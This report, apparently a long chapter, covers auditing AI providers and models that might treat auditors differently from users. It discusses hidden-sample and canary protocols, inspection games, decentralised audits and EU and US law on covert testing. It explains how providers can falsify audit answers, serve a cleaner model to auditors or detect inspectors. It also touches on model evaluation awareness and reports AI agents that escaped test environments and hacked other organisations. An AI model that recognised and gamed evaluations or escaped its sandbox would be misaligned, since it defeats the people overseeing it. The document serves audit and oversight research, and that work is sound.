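
The method assumes that the company's real system is accurate enough to keep its errors below the auditor's limit. Otherwise, the auditor will accuse an honest company. It also assumes that the correct answers in the auditor's private cases differ between the groups. If they are already perfectly even, altering answers to look fair moves them closer to the truth, and the auditor cannot detect the change. The company must also not know the auditor's cases or standards, because it could then choose answers that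 pass both the fairness and accuracy tests. Finally, the researchers assume the worst case for the auditor, in which the company recognises every query and sees all of them before it answers any.

Tests of the method used census records and photographs of celebrities, with 100 to 5,000 cases. When the task was to detect whether a person was smiling, the unfairness that a company could hide shrank towards zero as the number of cases grew. On harder tasks, a company could still hide some unfairness however many cases the auditor used, because honest systems also make many mistakes. Across the experiments, companies could conceal gaps of 10 to 20 percentage points between the groups.

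This method works when a company has to give worse answers to look fair. It would not catch an AI provider that sends auditors to a better model, because the answers they receive would contain fewer errors. To detect this, auditors need some record of what users received.

### A fault that looked like special treatment

Even a real difference between what auditors and users receive may have an innocent cause. In early 2026, people who used Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, complained that it had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three changes, none of which affected the API.

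| Change | Who noticed it | Dates |
|---|---|---|
| Lower default setting for how much the model reasons | Users who kept the default | 4 March to 7 April |
| A bug that kept discarding the model's earlier reasoning | Users who returned to a session after more than an hour | 26 March to 10 April |
| An instruction to write shorter replies | Users of the tool after the new instruction | 16 to 20 April |

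An auditor who tested the API during those weeks would have received better answers than people who used the tool, as if Anthropic had recognised auditors and favoured them. Anthropic made the first change deliberately to speed up the tool, and told users about it in the product. Anthropic describes the second change as a bug and says its tests of the third showed no loss of quality before release.

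Anthropic's own tests didn't reproduce the problems at first. InfoQ (2026) reports that staff were using different versions of the tool from the public, so testers and customers got different treatment by accident. An unrelated change to the display also hid the bug in most sessions. After the third change, a broader set of tests showed a 3 per cent drop in quality. If that means a fall from 80 to 77 per cent, an auditor would need about 2,900 trials in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting it.

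Most of this account comes from Anthropic, but users' records can be used to check part of it. According to InfoQ, Stella Laurenzo analysed 6,852 Claude Code session files and found that the tool had shifted from researching a problem first to editing code first. The postmortem doesn't confirm all of her claims, but the symptoms she reported fit the faults Anthropic described.

An automated audit could easily have missed the bug even inside Claude Code. If it opened a new session for every question, it would never have left one idle for an hour. The lower reasoning setting would have been easier to catch if the auditor kept the default, as most users did, and recorded it. That setting can also affect safety. Kaplan trained a model on medical advice, up to three-quarters of it harmful. When the model reasoned first, its answers were much like those of a model trained on correct advice, but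 the harm appeared when he turned reasoning off.

### Designs that remove innocent causes

Model updates are common enough to spoil a comparison between results from different weeks. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) checked 189 endpoints every hour for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes. The rate was 0.86 per endpoint per year, which implies about a 6 per cent chance of a change during a four-week audit. It varied widely between companies, and the study found no changes at OpenAI. The method couldn't distinguish a new model from new hardware, and the two companies that replied to the researchers' questions declined to give details.

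An update can also change a model's behaviour greatly while its name stays the same. Kaplan cites a study by Kirgis and colleagues that tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, through the same API name. The balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations reversed between the tests. An auditor avoids this problem by sending each question from both groups at the same moment, so that an update reaches both. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) describes a monitoring method that needs only the text of the answers and costs a thirtieth as much as its alternatives. An auditor could run a similar method throughout the study and analyse the results before and after each suspected change separately.

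Sending auditor and user queries at the same time also controls for differences in routing. Cai and colleagues note that a provider may send requests to a less busy version of a model when demand is high. Auditors who work during office hours may therefore reach a different version from users who write in the evening. Repeating the test at several times of day shows whether the result depends on load.

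Because AI systems can personalise their responses, auditors need to match accounts as well as use the identical wording of paired testing. The accounts should have the same subscription, country, language, settings and stored notes, and a similar age and history. Auditors can only match the features they think of, so they should also choose at random which accounts to identify as belonging to an auditor. Any remaining differences between the accounts then favour one group only by chance.

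Random assignment also keeps a provider's experiments on users from distorting the comparison, provided the auditor uses enough accounts as well as enough questions. If a provider tests a new model on 5 per cent of accounts, and the auditor uses one recognised account and one covert account, there is nearly a 10 per cent chance that exactly one of them is in the experiment. Asking a thousand questions from each account would then establish a real difference that has nothing to do with the audit.

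There are 70 ways to choose which four of eight accounts to identify. If the system treats all eight alike, there is a one-in-70 chance that the four identified accounts all do better than the other four. With only two accounts, one of them identified, the identified account will do better by chance half the time.

Faults are harder to plan for, because they can affect a few accounts for a few days. Repeated rounds help, since a fault that affects one group this week will probably have gone, or moved to other accounts, by the next. A lasting fault could still follow the same accounts through every round. The auditor can rule that out by swapping which group is visibly the auditor. Suppose the two groups have these failure rates, with about 770 independent trials in each group in each round:

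| Round | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Neither group identified | 3.1% | 2.9% |
| 2. Only group A identified | 1.0% | 3.0% |
| 3. Only group B identified | 3.0% | 1.1% |

Round 1 is the null test, and it shows that the groups start out alike. In rounds 2 and 3, whichever group has the auditor's identity has the low failure rate. A fault or a user experiment that favoured group A would still have favoured it in round 3, and an update would have changed both groups.

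The swap works only if the auditor can remove the identifying mark. The auditor can stop using a research institute's network address, but the provider may already have tagged the accounts. If group A's failure rate stays at 1 per cent in round 3, the provider may still recognise those accounts, or the accounts may be on a better model for an unrelated reason. The auditor would then have to repeat the test with new accounts.

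The mark can also change responses for reasons unrelated to auditing. A provider might treat all requests from an institution's network differently, perhaps as a precaution against automated abuse. The auditor can check for this by giving the other group a similar mark that doesn't suggest an audit, such as the network of an ordinary business. If both marks produce the same change, the provider is responding to institutions in general rather than to auditors.

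None of this tests whether the model itself recognises an audit, because both groups send it the same text. To test for evaluation awareness, the auditor has to keep the accounts the same and vary the text, for instance by comparing the model's answers to users' real questions with its answers to test questions on the same subjects. But the test questions may be harder or easier than the real ones, and changing the accounts will not correct for that.

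## Sampling when the inspected party can adapt

The sampling formulas used so far assume that the sampled items do not change. If a tenth of a store's prices are wrong, NIST's 100-item plan passes the store about once in 500 visits. The store cannot improve those odds by choosing which items to misprice, provided that the inspector picks items at random and staff cannot change prices afterwards. But staff who learn the selection in advance can pass by correcting at most 100 prices, and staff who learn the date can correct every price for that day.

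Dresher (1962), in *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements*, studied this problem for the RAND Corporation. An arms treaty might let inspectors examine only a few items from an assembly line, or only a few of the earth tremors that could be secret nuclear tests, and the inspected country might tamper with what the inspectors sample from. Dresher modeled the two sides as players in a game, each choosing a strategy knowing that the other is doing the same. *Inspection games*, by Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, traces how researchers later applied such models to accounting, insurance and pollution. *On the Inspection Game*, by Ferguson and Melolidakis, retells Dresher's version with a customs inspector and a smuggler.

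### One visit in three months

Suppose an inspector can visit a petrol station only once during a three-month period, and the station wants to cheat in one of those months. The station gains 1 if it succeeds and loses 1 if the inspector catches it. It notices when the inspector has visited.

If the visit is equally likely to come in any of the three months, the station's best reply is to wait for it and cheat afterwards. The station can do this unless the visit comes in the last month, so it cheats successfully two times in three and is never caught.

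The inspector does better by visiting in the first month with a chance of one in four, the second with one in four, and the last with one in two. Waiting to cheat until after the visit now succeeds only half the time, for an average gain of 0.5. Cheating in the first or second month succeeds three times in four and fails once, which also averages 0.5. No plan earns the station more than 0.5 on average, down from 0.67 when all three months were equally likely.

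von Stengel (2014), in *Recursive Inspection Games*, solved a general version. With one visit in n months and a penalty F times the gain, each month except the last gets a chance of 1/(n + F), and the last gets (1 + F)/(n + F). The station's average gain is then (n − 1)/(n + F). Even with a penalty of 19, a station that expects one visit in twelve months can gain 0.35 on average, because it is safe for the rest of the year once the visit is over.

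In this solution, the inspector inspects with the same probabilities whether the station plans one violation or several, and doesn't need to know whether the station has already cheated. This is useful in practice because inspectors rarely learn which violations they missed. The solution holds only if the penalty is proportional to what the station would have gained from the violation and the first detection ends the game.

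An inspector can also gain by announcing the probability of a visit, but not the dates. Maschler introduced this idea in *A price leadership method for solving the inspector's non-constant-sum game* (1966), and von Stengel extended it to repeated violations. At the right probability, cheating and complying are equally attractive, and the inspector could make complying the better choice by making visits very slightly more likely. The inspected party therefore complies as long as any visits remain, then cheats as often as it can once they run out.

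If an inspector draws lots each month with a one-in-six chance of a visit, there will be two visits a year on average, and a visit in March does not make one in April less likely. The drawback is that about 11 per cent of years pass without a visit. If an AI auditor instead runs one large study a year and publishes it immediately, the provider can guess that no audit will come in the next few months. Spreading smaller batches of queries over randomly chosen dates would remove that clue.

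### How likely detection has to be

Let g be the gain from an undetected violation, F the penalty for a detected one, and p the chance of detection. Compliance earns nothing extra, so cheating does not pay when

(1 − p) × g − p × F ≤ 0

which rearranges to

p ≥ g / (g + F)

*Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) gives the same condition for deterrence in different symbols. If the gain g is 1 and the penalty F is 19, a 5 per cent chance of detection is enough. If the penalty only equals the gain, the chance has to be 50 per cent.

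A public transport passenger caught without a ticket pays the fine instead of the fare, so ticket checks deter fare dodging if the chance of being checked is at least the fare divided by the fine. With a €2 fare and a €40 fine, inspectors need to check one passenger in 20. In 1997 Munich's city treasurer complained that ticket inspectors brought in only about half of what they cost. Avenhaus found that Munich checked passengers at about the rate given by the formula, and that in the model the fines should have covered the cost. He suggested that they fell short partly because habitual fare dodgers often recognised the inspectors in time.

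Deterrence requires many more inspections when the inspected party can recognise inspectors. Suppose a petrol station gives short measure all month, but recognises inspectors 90 per cent of the time and serves them full measure. With g at 1 and F at 19, deterrence requires a 5 per cent chance of detection. Inspectors must therefore visit in half of all months, since only one inspection in ten can catch anything. If the station instead decides whether to cheat sale by sale, inspectors must make about 34 per cent of all purchases. This share is lower than half because a cheat who spots an inspector also gives up the gain on that sale, but it is still far more than any inspectorate could afford.

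The chance of detecting a fault is the product of three probabilities: that an inspection happens, that the inspected party fails to recognise it, and that the test would reveal the fault. If these are 50, 50 and 20 per cent, the chance of detection is 5 per cent. Random timing stops a cheat from knowing when there is no chance of an inspection, concealment makes an inspection harder to recognise, and unusual quantities or questions make the test more likely to reveal the fault. If any of the three probabilities is zero, the chance of detection is also zero, so daily tests of the Mepco pumps at exactly five gallons would have deterred nobody.

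False accusations weaken deterrence too, because they make honesty less rewarding. If an honest business has a chance α of paying a cost c for something it did not do, the condition becomes

p ≥ (g + α × c) / (g + F)

With a 10 per cent chance of wrongly incurring the full penalty of 19, the required chance of detection rises from 5 to 14.5 per cent.

Avenhaus also points out that if everyone complies, inspections produce only false alarms. The inspector is then tempted to stop, which would make cheating worthwhile again. A credible public commitment to keep inspecting solves this, which is another reason to announce the chances of inspection.

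Most AI auditors cannot impose a fine, so F is the provider's loss from bad publicity or lost customers, and the required chance of detection may be high. Deterrence also works only on people who weigh gains against penalties. The threat of a penalty can give a company a reason to look for evaluation awareness in its model, but it has no direct effect on behavior the model learned in training.

### Whether cleverly chosen questions help

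A company might behave honestly during an audit and change its system the next day. *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2024) studies how far the choice of questions can limit such a change. It uses Yan and Zhang's framework of manipulation-proof auditing, in which the company answers truthfully, then may replace its model with any other of the same general type, such as another decision tree. The replacement must give the same answers to the audited questions, because the auditor could ask them again. The audit is manipulation-proof if no permitted replacement could change the measured result by more than a small amount.

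For a simple model, well-chosen questions achieve this. Suppose a lender approves everyone whose income is above a threshold between zero and £100,000. An auditor who halves the remaining range with each question can locate the threshold to within £800 in seven questions. Any other threshold that fits the answers would treat nearly everyone the same way.

A flexible model has no such simple rule to find. Suppose a lender has 1,000 male and 1,000 female applicants, and the auditor checks 100 of each and finds that half of each sample was approved. If the replacement can give any answers to the other 1,800, it could approve every remaining man and no remaining woman, which would bring the approval rates to 95 per cent for men and 5 per cent for women. It could also do the reverse, so the gap in approval rates could be anywhere from 0.9 in the men's favour to 0.9 in the women's, a range of 1.8.

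Godinot and colleagues proved that for such a model the range is always

2 − (share of group A audited + share of group B audited)

The formula depends only on how many people the auditor picks from each group, not on which ones, so no method of choosing questions can beat random sampling. The proof also covers an auditor who does not know what type of model the company uses, since that auditor cannot rule out any set of answers.

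The experiments covered about 500 configurations of four model types on three datasets, auditing a tenth of each dataset. On the two larger datasets, simple linear models left little room for change. The most flexible tree-based models left close to the maximum room for change on two of the three datasets. On the smallest dataset, with 395 students, even simple models could fit the data well enough to be hard to audit.

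The range extends to the worst cases that the audit cannot rule out. It is much wider than what a company is likely to do, because a lender that refused every remaining woman would lose good customers. A fresh random sample taken afterward would also expose the change at once. The theorem is therefore a reason to repeat audits at random times instead of trying to design one perfect set of questions.

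The framework fits chatbots less well, because their answers vary by chance. It also assumes the company tells the truth during the audit. The Volkswagen and Uber cases show why an auditor might not want to rely on that.

### Hiding the sample

In August 2026, Godinot and colleagues proposed a defence against companies that falsify their answers during an audit. They measure fairness by the gap between two groups' approval rates and pass a system if the gap is within a set tolerance.

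In an ordinary audit, the inspected party can hide a violation by falsifying very few answers. If the audit asks 400 questions, half about men and half about women, changing one man's approval to a refusal lowers the men's approval rate by 1/200, or 0.005. If the men's rate exceeds the women's by 0.01 more than the tolerance, two such changes remove the excess.

The auditor can set a trap with canaries, which are queries whose true answers the auditor already has from another source. If the company changes m of n answers, the auditor includes k canaries, and each has a chance q of going unrecognised, then

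P(detection) = 1 − (1 − q × m/n)^k

With two changes in 400 answers, five canaries and a q of 0.8, the chance of detection is 1 − 0.996^5, or about 2 per cent. The auditor would need about 170 canaries for an even chance.

The proposed protocol, an oblivious audit, makes the company answer many more questions than the auditor will read, without knowing which ones matter:

1. The company and the auditor agree on a large candidate set, such as 2,000 loan applications.
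2. The company answers all 2,000 and sends the auditor a cryptographic digest of the answers, so that it cannot alter them later without the auditor noticing.
3. The auditor picks 400 applications at random, adds the canaries, and retrieves those answers through a technique called private information retrieval.
4. The auditor calculates the gap from the retrieved answers, compares it with the tolerance, and checks the canaries.

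Private information retrieval lets someone read one entry in a table without the table's owner learning which one. In a simplified example, the table contains the answers 1, 0, 1 and 1, and the auditor wants the third. The auditor encrypts the list 0, 0, 1, 0 and sends it to the company. The company multiplies each answer by the matching encrypted number and adds the results, which this kind of encryption lets it do without decrypting anything. The total is an encrypted copy of the third answer, which only the auditor can read. The company cannot tell an encrypted 0 from an encrypted 1, so it cannot tell which answer the auditor requested.

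The method takes little computing time. In tests by Godinot and colleagues, each retrieval took about a millisecond from a table of 128 kilobytes and under four seconds from one of 8 gigabytes. The auditor also learns no more about the company's system than in an ordinary audit of 400 questions, which may make companies more willing to accept the method.

### What the theorem proves

A company that does not know the sample has to allow for bad luck. If it brings the gap among all 2,000 candidates down to exactly the tolerance, the gap in a random sample of 400 will still be too large about half the time. It has to overcorrect. The paper's main theorem gives the number of changes as

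(excess gap + √(2 × ln(4/δ) / n_min)) × N_min

Here δ is the risk of failing that the company accepts, n_min is the size of the smaller group in the sample, and N_min is that group's size in the candidate set. For an excess of 0.01, a 5 per cent risk and equal groups, the square root is 0.209, and the formula gives (0.01 + 0.209) × 1,000, or 220 changes. Five canaries would then detect the falsification about 37 per cent of the time, compared with 2 per cent in the ordinary audit.

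That comparison overstates the protocol's advantage. The paper's abstract says that a cheating provider "must falsify a significantly larger number of responses", but the theorem proves only that 220 changes are enough to pass with 95 per cent probability, not that fewer would fail. For the ordinary audit, two changes is a true minimum, so the paper compares a minimum with a number that may be higher than necessary. A tighter formula in the paper's appendix lowers the 220 changes to 198 and the chance of detection to 34 per cent.

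Estimating the sampling error gives a better idea of what a company would need. Suppose the tolerance is 0.25 and the company approves 63 per cent of men and 37 per cent of women, a gap of 0.26. Across random samples of 200 men and 200 women from the candidate set, the gap has a standard deviation of about 0.04.

| Audit | Answers changed | Chance of passing | Chance that five canaries detect it |
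|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, 400 known questions | 2 | Certain | 2% |
| Oblivious, 2,000 candidates | 0 | About 40% | 0 |
| Oblivious, 2,000 candidates | 10 | About 50% | 2% |
| Oblivious, 2,000 candidates | 80 | About 95% | 15% |
| Oblivious, 2,000 candidates | 220 | Almost certain | 37% |

The protocol still helps, because a company that wants to pass as reliably as the theorem promises has to change about 80 answers, which raises its risk of detection from 2 to about 15 per cent. But a company that accepts an even chance of passing can change ten answers and run no more risk of detection than before. A company that changes nothing passes about four times in ten, because a sample of 400 is too small to measure an excess of 0.01.

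A larger candidate set does not improve detection by itself. With 20,000 candidates, the theorem's recipe requires 2,194 changes, but that is still about 11 per cent of the answers, and five canaries still detect the changes about 37 per cent of the time. Adding canaries helps more. If a company changes 80 of 2,000 answers, 22 canaries would give an even chance of detection.

The paper's experiments also warrant caution. They simulate a company that wants to hide half of its gap, in seven settings drawn from data on credit, criminal justice and hate speech. With 50 canaries, the protocol raised the chance of detection from 20 to 36 per cent for one credit dataset and from 68 to 90 per cent for the largest gap in the criminal-justice data. For the hate-speech data, where one group was small, the chance rose only from 1.5 to 2.8 per cent.

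In all seven settings, however, the theorem's safety margin was larger than the tolerance, so the recipe would have required a gap below zero. The researchers instead counted the changes needed to remove the whole gap, which is twice the amount the company wanted to hide. That choice accounts for most of the improvement in detection, which is roughly twofold where the chances of detection are small.

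### Answering every question with a cleaner model

Instead of altering individual answers, a company could train a second, fairer model, use it to answer all 2,000 candidates, and keep the original for its customers. Any random sample of 400 would then look fair. The digest would not help, because it fixes the answers but doesn't prove which model produced them. Godinot and colleagues acknowledge that a company can adjust its answers across the whole candidate set, since the company has to know what the set contains.

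Whether the canaries would catch this depends on where their answers came from. The paper suggests two sources, crowdsourced labels and the company's public service, which test different things. Crowdsourced labels record what people think the right answer is, so a cleaner model could match them as well as the original does, or better. The models in the credit experiments were right about 82 per cent of the time. At that rate, an honest company's model would get at least one of five such canaries wrong 63 per cent of the time, so an auditor could not treat one mismatch as proof of cheating.

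Answers from the public service are a better test because they show what a customer would have received. If the cleaner model disagrees with the public one on a tenth of the candidates, and q is again 0.8, five canaries have about a 34 per cent chance of detecting the difference, and 50 have a nearly 99 per cent chance. This is a small version of the two-source comparison described earlier.

The auditor has to collect those public answers before agreeing on the candidate set, because afterwards the company could watch its public service for any of the 2,000 questions and send them to the cleaner model. Meta's staff did something similar when they searched for what regulators searched for. The company might still find canaries collected beforehand by searching its logs for the candidate questions, and then repeat the answers it gave earlier. Choosing questions that many customers ask would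 make this search less useful. An auditor who could covertly put all 2,000 questions to the public service would not need the protocol, because they could calculate the gap from the answers.

In a stronger design, the auditor would send encrypted questions to a model that the company had committed to in advance, so the company would never see a list of candidates. Godinot and colleagues consider this too slow and restrictive for most current uses. Someone would also still have to show that the committed model is the one that serves customers.

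The protocol, like other checks that match individual answers, works better for yes-or-no decisions such as loan approvals than for conversation. Hiding the sample does not prevent evaluation awareness. The model reads every candidate to answer it, so if all 2,000 look like test questions, it may treat them all as tests.

### When an auditor is working for the company

Several auditors can pool their results when none of them has enough suitable questions on its own. A hospital and an employer, for example, might each query the same model with confidential records and share only the totals. But the audited company could then influence the audit by recruiting one of the auditors.

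Suppose 20 honest auditors each test 100 men and 100 women, and the model approves 60 per cent of the men and 40 per cent of the women. A dishonest auditor then joins and reports that the model refused 100 men and approved 100 women. The pooled rates become 57 and 43 per cent, and the gap falls from 20 percentage points to 14. The honest auditors cannot check the false report because they never see the records behind it.

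Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing*, tested such attacks on a language model that labelled online comments as toxic or harmless. The true gap between comments about Christians and comments about Muslims was 0.23. Twenty honest auditors exchanged totals over many rounds, and every auditor, honest or false, could add only a fixed number of queries per round. One false auditor that adjusted its reports each round brought the pooled gap within the tolerance after about 80 per cent of the rounds, while three did so after about 10 per cent.

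Biswas and colleagues compare each auditor's new report with that auditor's earlier ones. Discarding all unusual reports would also exclude those from an honest hospital with unusual patients. If the largest deviation is S standard deviations, the new report gets a weight of 1/(1 + S)². Suppose an auditor has so far reported that the model approved half of the women, and now reports 70 approvals out of 100. That is four standard deviations above the expected 50, so the report keeps only 1/25 of its weight.

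The defence reduced the error in the pooled gap by up to 78 per cent on average. Even when 49 per cent of the auditors were false, no very or moderately unfair model passed as fair. Verdicts on models just outside the tolerance were harder to protect, because a small shift could change them.

These results assume that the false auditors do not coordinate, that nobody can join under several names, and that the company cannot tell the auditors' queries from ordinary traffic. A company that could tell them apart would not need to recruit false auditors. The consistency check would also miss a false auditor who told the same lie from the first round onward, because that auditor's reports would always be consistent. To catch that auditor, someone with permission to see the confidential records would have to repeat a random sample of each auditor's queries.

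## The law on covert testing and the evidence it yields

A regulator can act on a covert test only if the law allowed the test and a court will accept the result. In Europe, a statute usually gives officials the power to buy in secret. Most AI auditors have no such power and are in the same legal position as any other customer.

### Officials who buy under a false name

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2017/2394* (2017) sets out the minimum powers of consumer-protection authorities in the EU. They can buy goods or services as test purchases, "where necessary, under a cover identity", and then inspect, dismantle or test what they bought. For example, an officer could subscribe to a chatbot under an invented name to see whether the company hides a renewal charge. The regulation covers cross-border breaches of consumer law, and officers must use their powers in proportion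 to the likely harm. An authority can also instruct a designated body, such as a consumer organisation, to gather the evidence.

Another EU law, the Market Surveillance Regulation of 2019 (EUR-Lex, 2024), covers checks on whether products on sale comply with the rules. It lets officials obtain samples under a cover identity and reverse-engineer them. Authorities choose what to check according to risk and must consider consumer complaints, among other factors. An authority in one member state can use evidence from an authority in another without further formalities.

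British officials have similar powers. *Power to make test purchases*, a provision in trading regulations of 2008, lets an enforcement authority buy a product or "enter into an agreement" for one, wording that fits a subscription. The Consumer Rights Act 2015 gives trading standards officers a similar power to enforce many consumer laws. Officers need separate authorisation under surveillance law if they form a relationship with someone to obtain information secretly, but Home Office guidance does not normally treat a simple purchase as a relationship. A conversation with a chatbot should not count either, though a long exchange with the company's support staff might.

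American officials generally need no special power to buy what a business offers to everyone. In *Maryland v. Macon* (1985), a detective bought two magazines from an adult bookshop without identifying himself. The Supreme Court held that this was neither a search nor a seizure, since the shop was open to the public and the clerk sold the magazines willingly. The Federal Trade Commission has used teenagers as undercover shoppers, and reported in 2013 that 13 per cent of those who tried to buy a video game rated for people aged 17 and over succeeded.

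An officer who has to pay will find it harder to use a false name, because EU rules against money laundering require banks to be able to identify the payer at every stage of a transfer. In June 2024 the Dutch government suggested changing these rules to allow test purchases under a cover identity, according to correspondence on Dutch technologist Bert Hubert's website, berthub.eu. An officer testing a chatbot can avoid the problem by using a free account, but the result then does not cover the service that paying customers receive.

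### What the AI Act allows

The EU's AI Act of 2024 applies the market-surveillance powers to AI. Under the current text of its *Article 74*, the word "product" in the 2019 regulation includes AI systems, and officials can obtain samples remotely, so an officer can test a chatbot from a desk. The article does not explain what a "sample" is when a system writes each answer on request, but the natural reading is an account and the answers it receives.

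Drechsler and Vogiatzoglou (2025), in *Market Surveillance and Control of AI Systems in the Union Market*, explain that the 2019 regulation applies wherever the AI Act has no specific rule. They also quote a passage from the Act's preamble that lets authorities act on any AI system that presents a risk, although the Act imposes no specific duties for most systems.

For the best-known chatbots, these powers belong to the AI Office, which is part of the European Commission. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the AI Act to make the office solely responsible for most systems whose provider also developed the underlying model. The office has every power listed in the 2019 regulation, including the use of a cover identity, and can use them before it opens an investigation. It has to notify the company once it opens one, so covert tests are likely to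 work best before then, while the company has no particular reason to expect them.

When the AI Office carries out an inspection, on site or remotely, it must tell the provider what the inspection is about, but it probably does not have to announce remote samples. The clause that imposes this duty does not list the sampling power itself, and a cover identity would be useless if officials had to reveal it first. A provider might still argue that the duty extends to remote samples, because the clause cites Article 74's rule on remote powers, which covers samples as well as inspections.

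The AI Office can test only for breaches of duties that already apply, and the 2026 amendments postponed some of the most important ones:

| Duty under the AI Act | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Bans on practices such as harmful manipulation | 2 February 2025 |
| Telling people that they are dealing with an AI system | 2 August 2026 |
| Marking AI-generated content so that software can detect it | 2 August 2026, or 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market |
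| Bans on systems that make sexual images of real people without consent, or child sexual abuse material | 2 December 2026 |
| Rules for high-risk uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring | 2 December 2027 |
| Rules for high-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

Covert tests suit the duties on disclosure and marking. An officer can talk to a company's chatbot and see whether it identifies itself as AI, or save an image and check it for the mark. But a covert test of a recruitment system could not prove a breach of the high-risk rules, because those rules do not apply yet.

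None of these duties requires a provider to treat auditors and users alike, and the Act has no equivalent of vehicle law's ban on defeat devices. Proof that a provider treated auditors differently would mainly help to show that it had breached some other duty or misled officials. The AI Office can fine a provider for giving it incorrect or misleading information.

A covert test may eventually help officials get access to a high-risk system's source code. Under Article 74, they can demand the code only if they need it to check whether the system meets the high-risk requirements, and if checks of the provider's documents and other tests have been exhausted or have proved insufficient. If testers using ordinary accounts got results that contradicted the documents, officials would have a good argument that the documents were not enough.

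### Testing a model with the provider's knowledge

The European Commission has a separate power to evaluate general-purpose AI models, which companies use to build chatbots and other products. *Article 92* allows an evaluation if the information the Commission has gathered is not enough to judge compliance, or to investigate risks that could affect the EU as a whole. The Commission's request for access must state its legal basis, purpose and reasons. The provider therefore knows that an evaluation is coming, just as a petrol station knows that its pumps will be tested when an inspector arrives with a prover.

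Evaluators can get far more access than a customer has. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows access to the model's weights (the numbers that training produces), the computers that run the model and anything else the provider's own staff can reach. The Commission can also make the provider turn off any logging that would record what the evaluators do. That would make it harder for the provider to do what Meta did and clean up only what officials check.

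Even with the logs turned off, the model under evaluation may not be the one that serves the public. To check, the AI Office could test the provider's chatbot from covert accounts and compare the results with those from the evaluation. It has the legal power to run both tests, because Article 74 covers the chatbot as an AI system and Article 92 covers the model. The comparison would have to account for the instructions and filters that the chatbot adds to the model.

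Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that by early December the Commission had only sent the two companies letters requesting information, although formal investigations could open that month or in January. The requests concern AI agents that broke out of test environments and hacked other organisations. A test purchase would not have uncovered those incidents, because they happened during the companies' internal testing. In the Temu case, by contrast, the Commission's evidence included a mystery shopping exercise.

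### Audit laws in three American states

California, New York and Illinois regulate the largest developers mainly through disclosure. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires them to publish a framework that explains how they assess and limit catastrophic risks. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and requires such reports within 72 hours. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the same time and requires annual independent audits from 2028.

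None of these duties involves covert testing of the public product. Illinois's annual audit goes furthest, but the developer knows when it is taking place. The auditor may see internal records that customers cannot, but still not learn whether ordinary users get the same safeguards. An auditor could also test through covert accounts, provided the people running the audit do not tell the staff running the service.

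Covert evidence could still help enforce California's law, which forbids developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about whether they follow their own frameworks. Suppose a framework promises that a safety filter checks every request about dangerous pathogens, but ordinary accounts repeatedly get answers the filter should have blocked. The state's attorney general could ask the developer to explain. The transcripts alone might not prove a violation, because the filter may have checked the requests and failed to block the answers, and the law exempts reasonable statements made in good faith.

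### When a private tester can sue

A person who poses as a customer and finds discrimination may be able to sue over it, even if they never wanted the product. The leading American case is *Havens Realty Corp. v. Coleman* (1982). Sylvia Coleman, who was Black, and Kent Willis, who was white, asked the same company about apartments near Richmond, Virginia. The company told Coleman none were available and told Willis some were.

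The Supreme Court held that Coleman had standing, the right to bring a case. The Fair Housing Act gives "any person" a right to truthful information about available housing, so the lie injured her even though she expected it and did not intend to rent. Willis could not sue as a tester because he had been told the truth.

*Havens* would apply to a letting agent's chatbot that told Black testers there were no flats. It would not help someone who found that a general chatbot gave some users worse medical advice, unless a law gave that person a right to better advice. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), the Supreme Court stressed that a plaintiff in federal court needs a concrete injury as well as a breach of a statute. Two years later it agreed to decide whether a disabled woman could sue hotels she had no plans to visit because their websites lacked information, but it dismissed the case without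 answering the question.

Some local laws make it easier for testers to sue. The District of Columbia's consumer law lets individuals and non-profit organisations sue over goods or services they obtained "in order to test or evaluate" them. An auditor with a chatbot subscription is closer to that description than to the one in the Fair Housing Act.

Posing as a customer is usually safer in law than posing as an employee, and an auditor who opens a chatbot account is more like a customer. In *Desnick v. American Broadcasting Companies* (1995), a television programme sent people with hidden cameras to eye clinics as patients. A federal appeals court held that this was not trespass and compared the fake patients to housing testers. In *Food Lion v. Capital Cities/ABC* (1999), reporters used false CVs to get jobs in a supermarket chain and film its handling of food. Another appeals court found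 them liable for trespass and disloyalty to their employer, though it upheld only two dollars in damages.

### Terms of service

AI providers' terms commonly forbid automated use of their apps, attempts to bypass safeguards and false details at registration. An auditor who registers as a fictional 13-year-old or uses a program to send thousands of questions may break several of these rules. In the United States, whether this is also a crime depends on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which prohibits accessing a computer without authorisation.

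In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), researchers wanted to create false profiles on job sites to look for discrimination, but feared prosecution under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act because the sites' terms banned such profiles. The remaining plaintiffs included Alan Mislove and Christo Wilson, who had also worked on a 2014 study of personalised prices. A federal judge in Washington, D.C. ruled that breaking such terms did not by itself violate the Act, and dismissed the case because the researchers no longer had reason to fear prosecution under it. Other courts do not have to follow that ruling.

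The Supreme Court narrowed the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). It held that a police officer who looked up a number plate for money had not violated the Act, because he was allowed to enter the database he misused. The court did not decide whether a contract can make access unauthorised or only a technical barrier can. A tester who returns after the provider has blocked the account and sent a written warning is in a weaker position. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), an appeals court held a company liable for continuing after a block and a written warning.

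Providers can also sue for breach of contract. In 2022 an appeals court held that the data company hiQ probably did not violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act by collecting public LinkedIn profiles. Later that year a lower court found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement, and hiQ accepted a judgment for $500,000. X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate in 2023, partly for collecting posts in breach of its terms. A judge dismissed the suit in March 2024, finding that X wanted to punish the group for its criticism, and X appealed.

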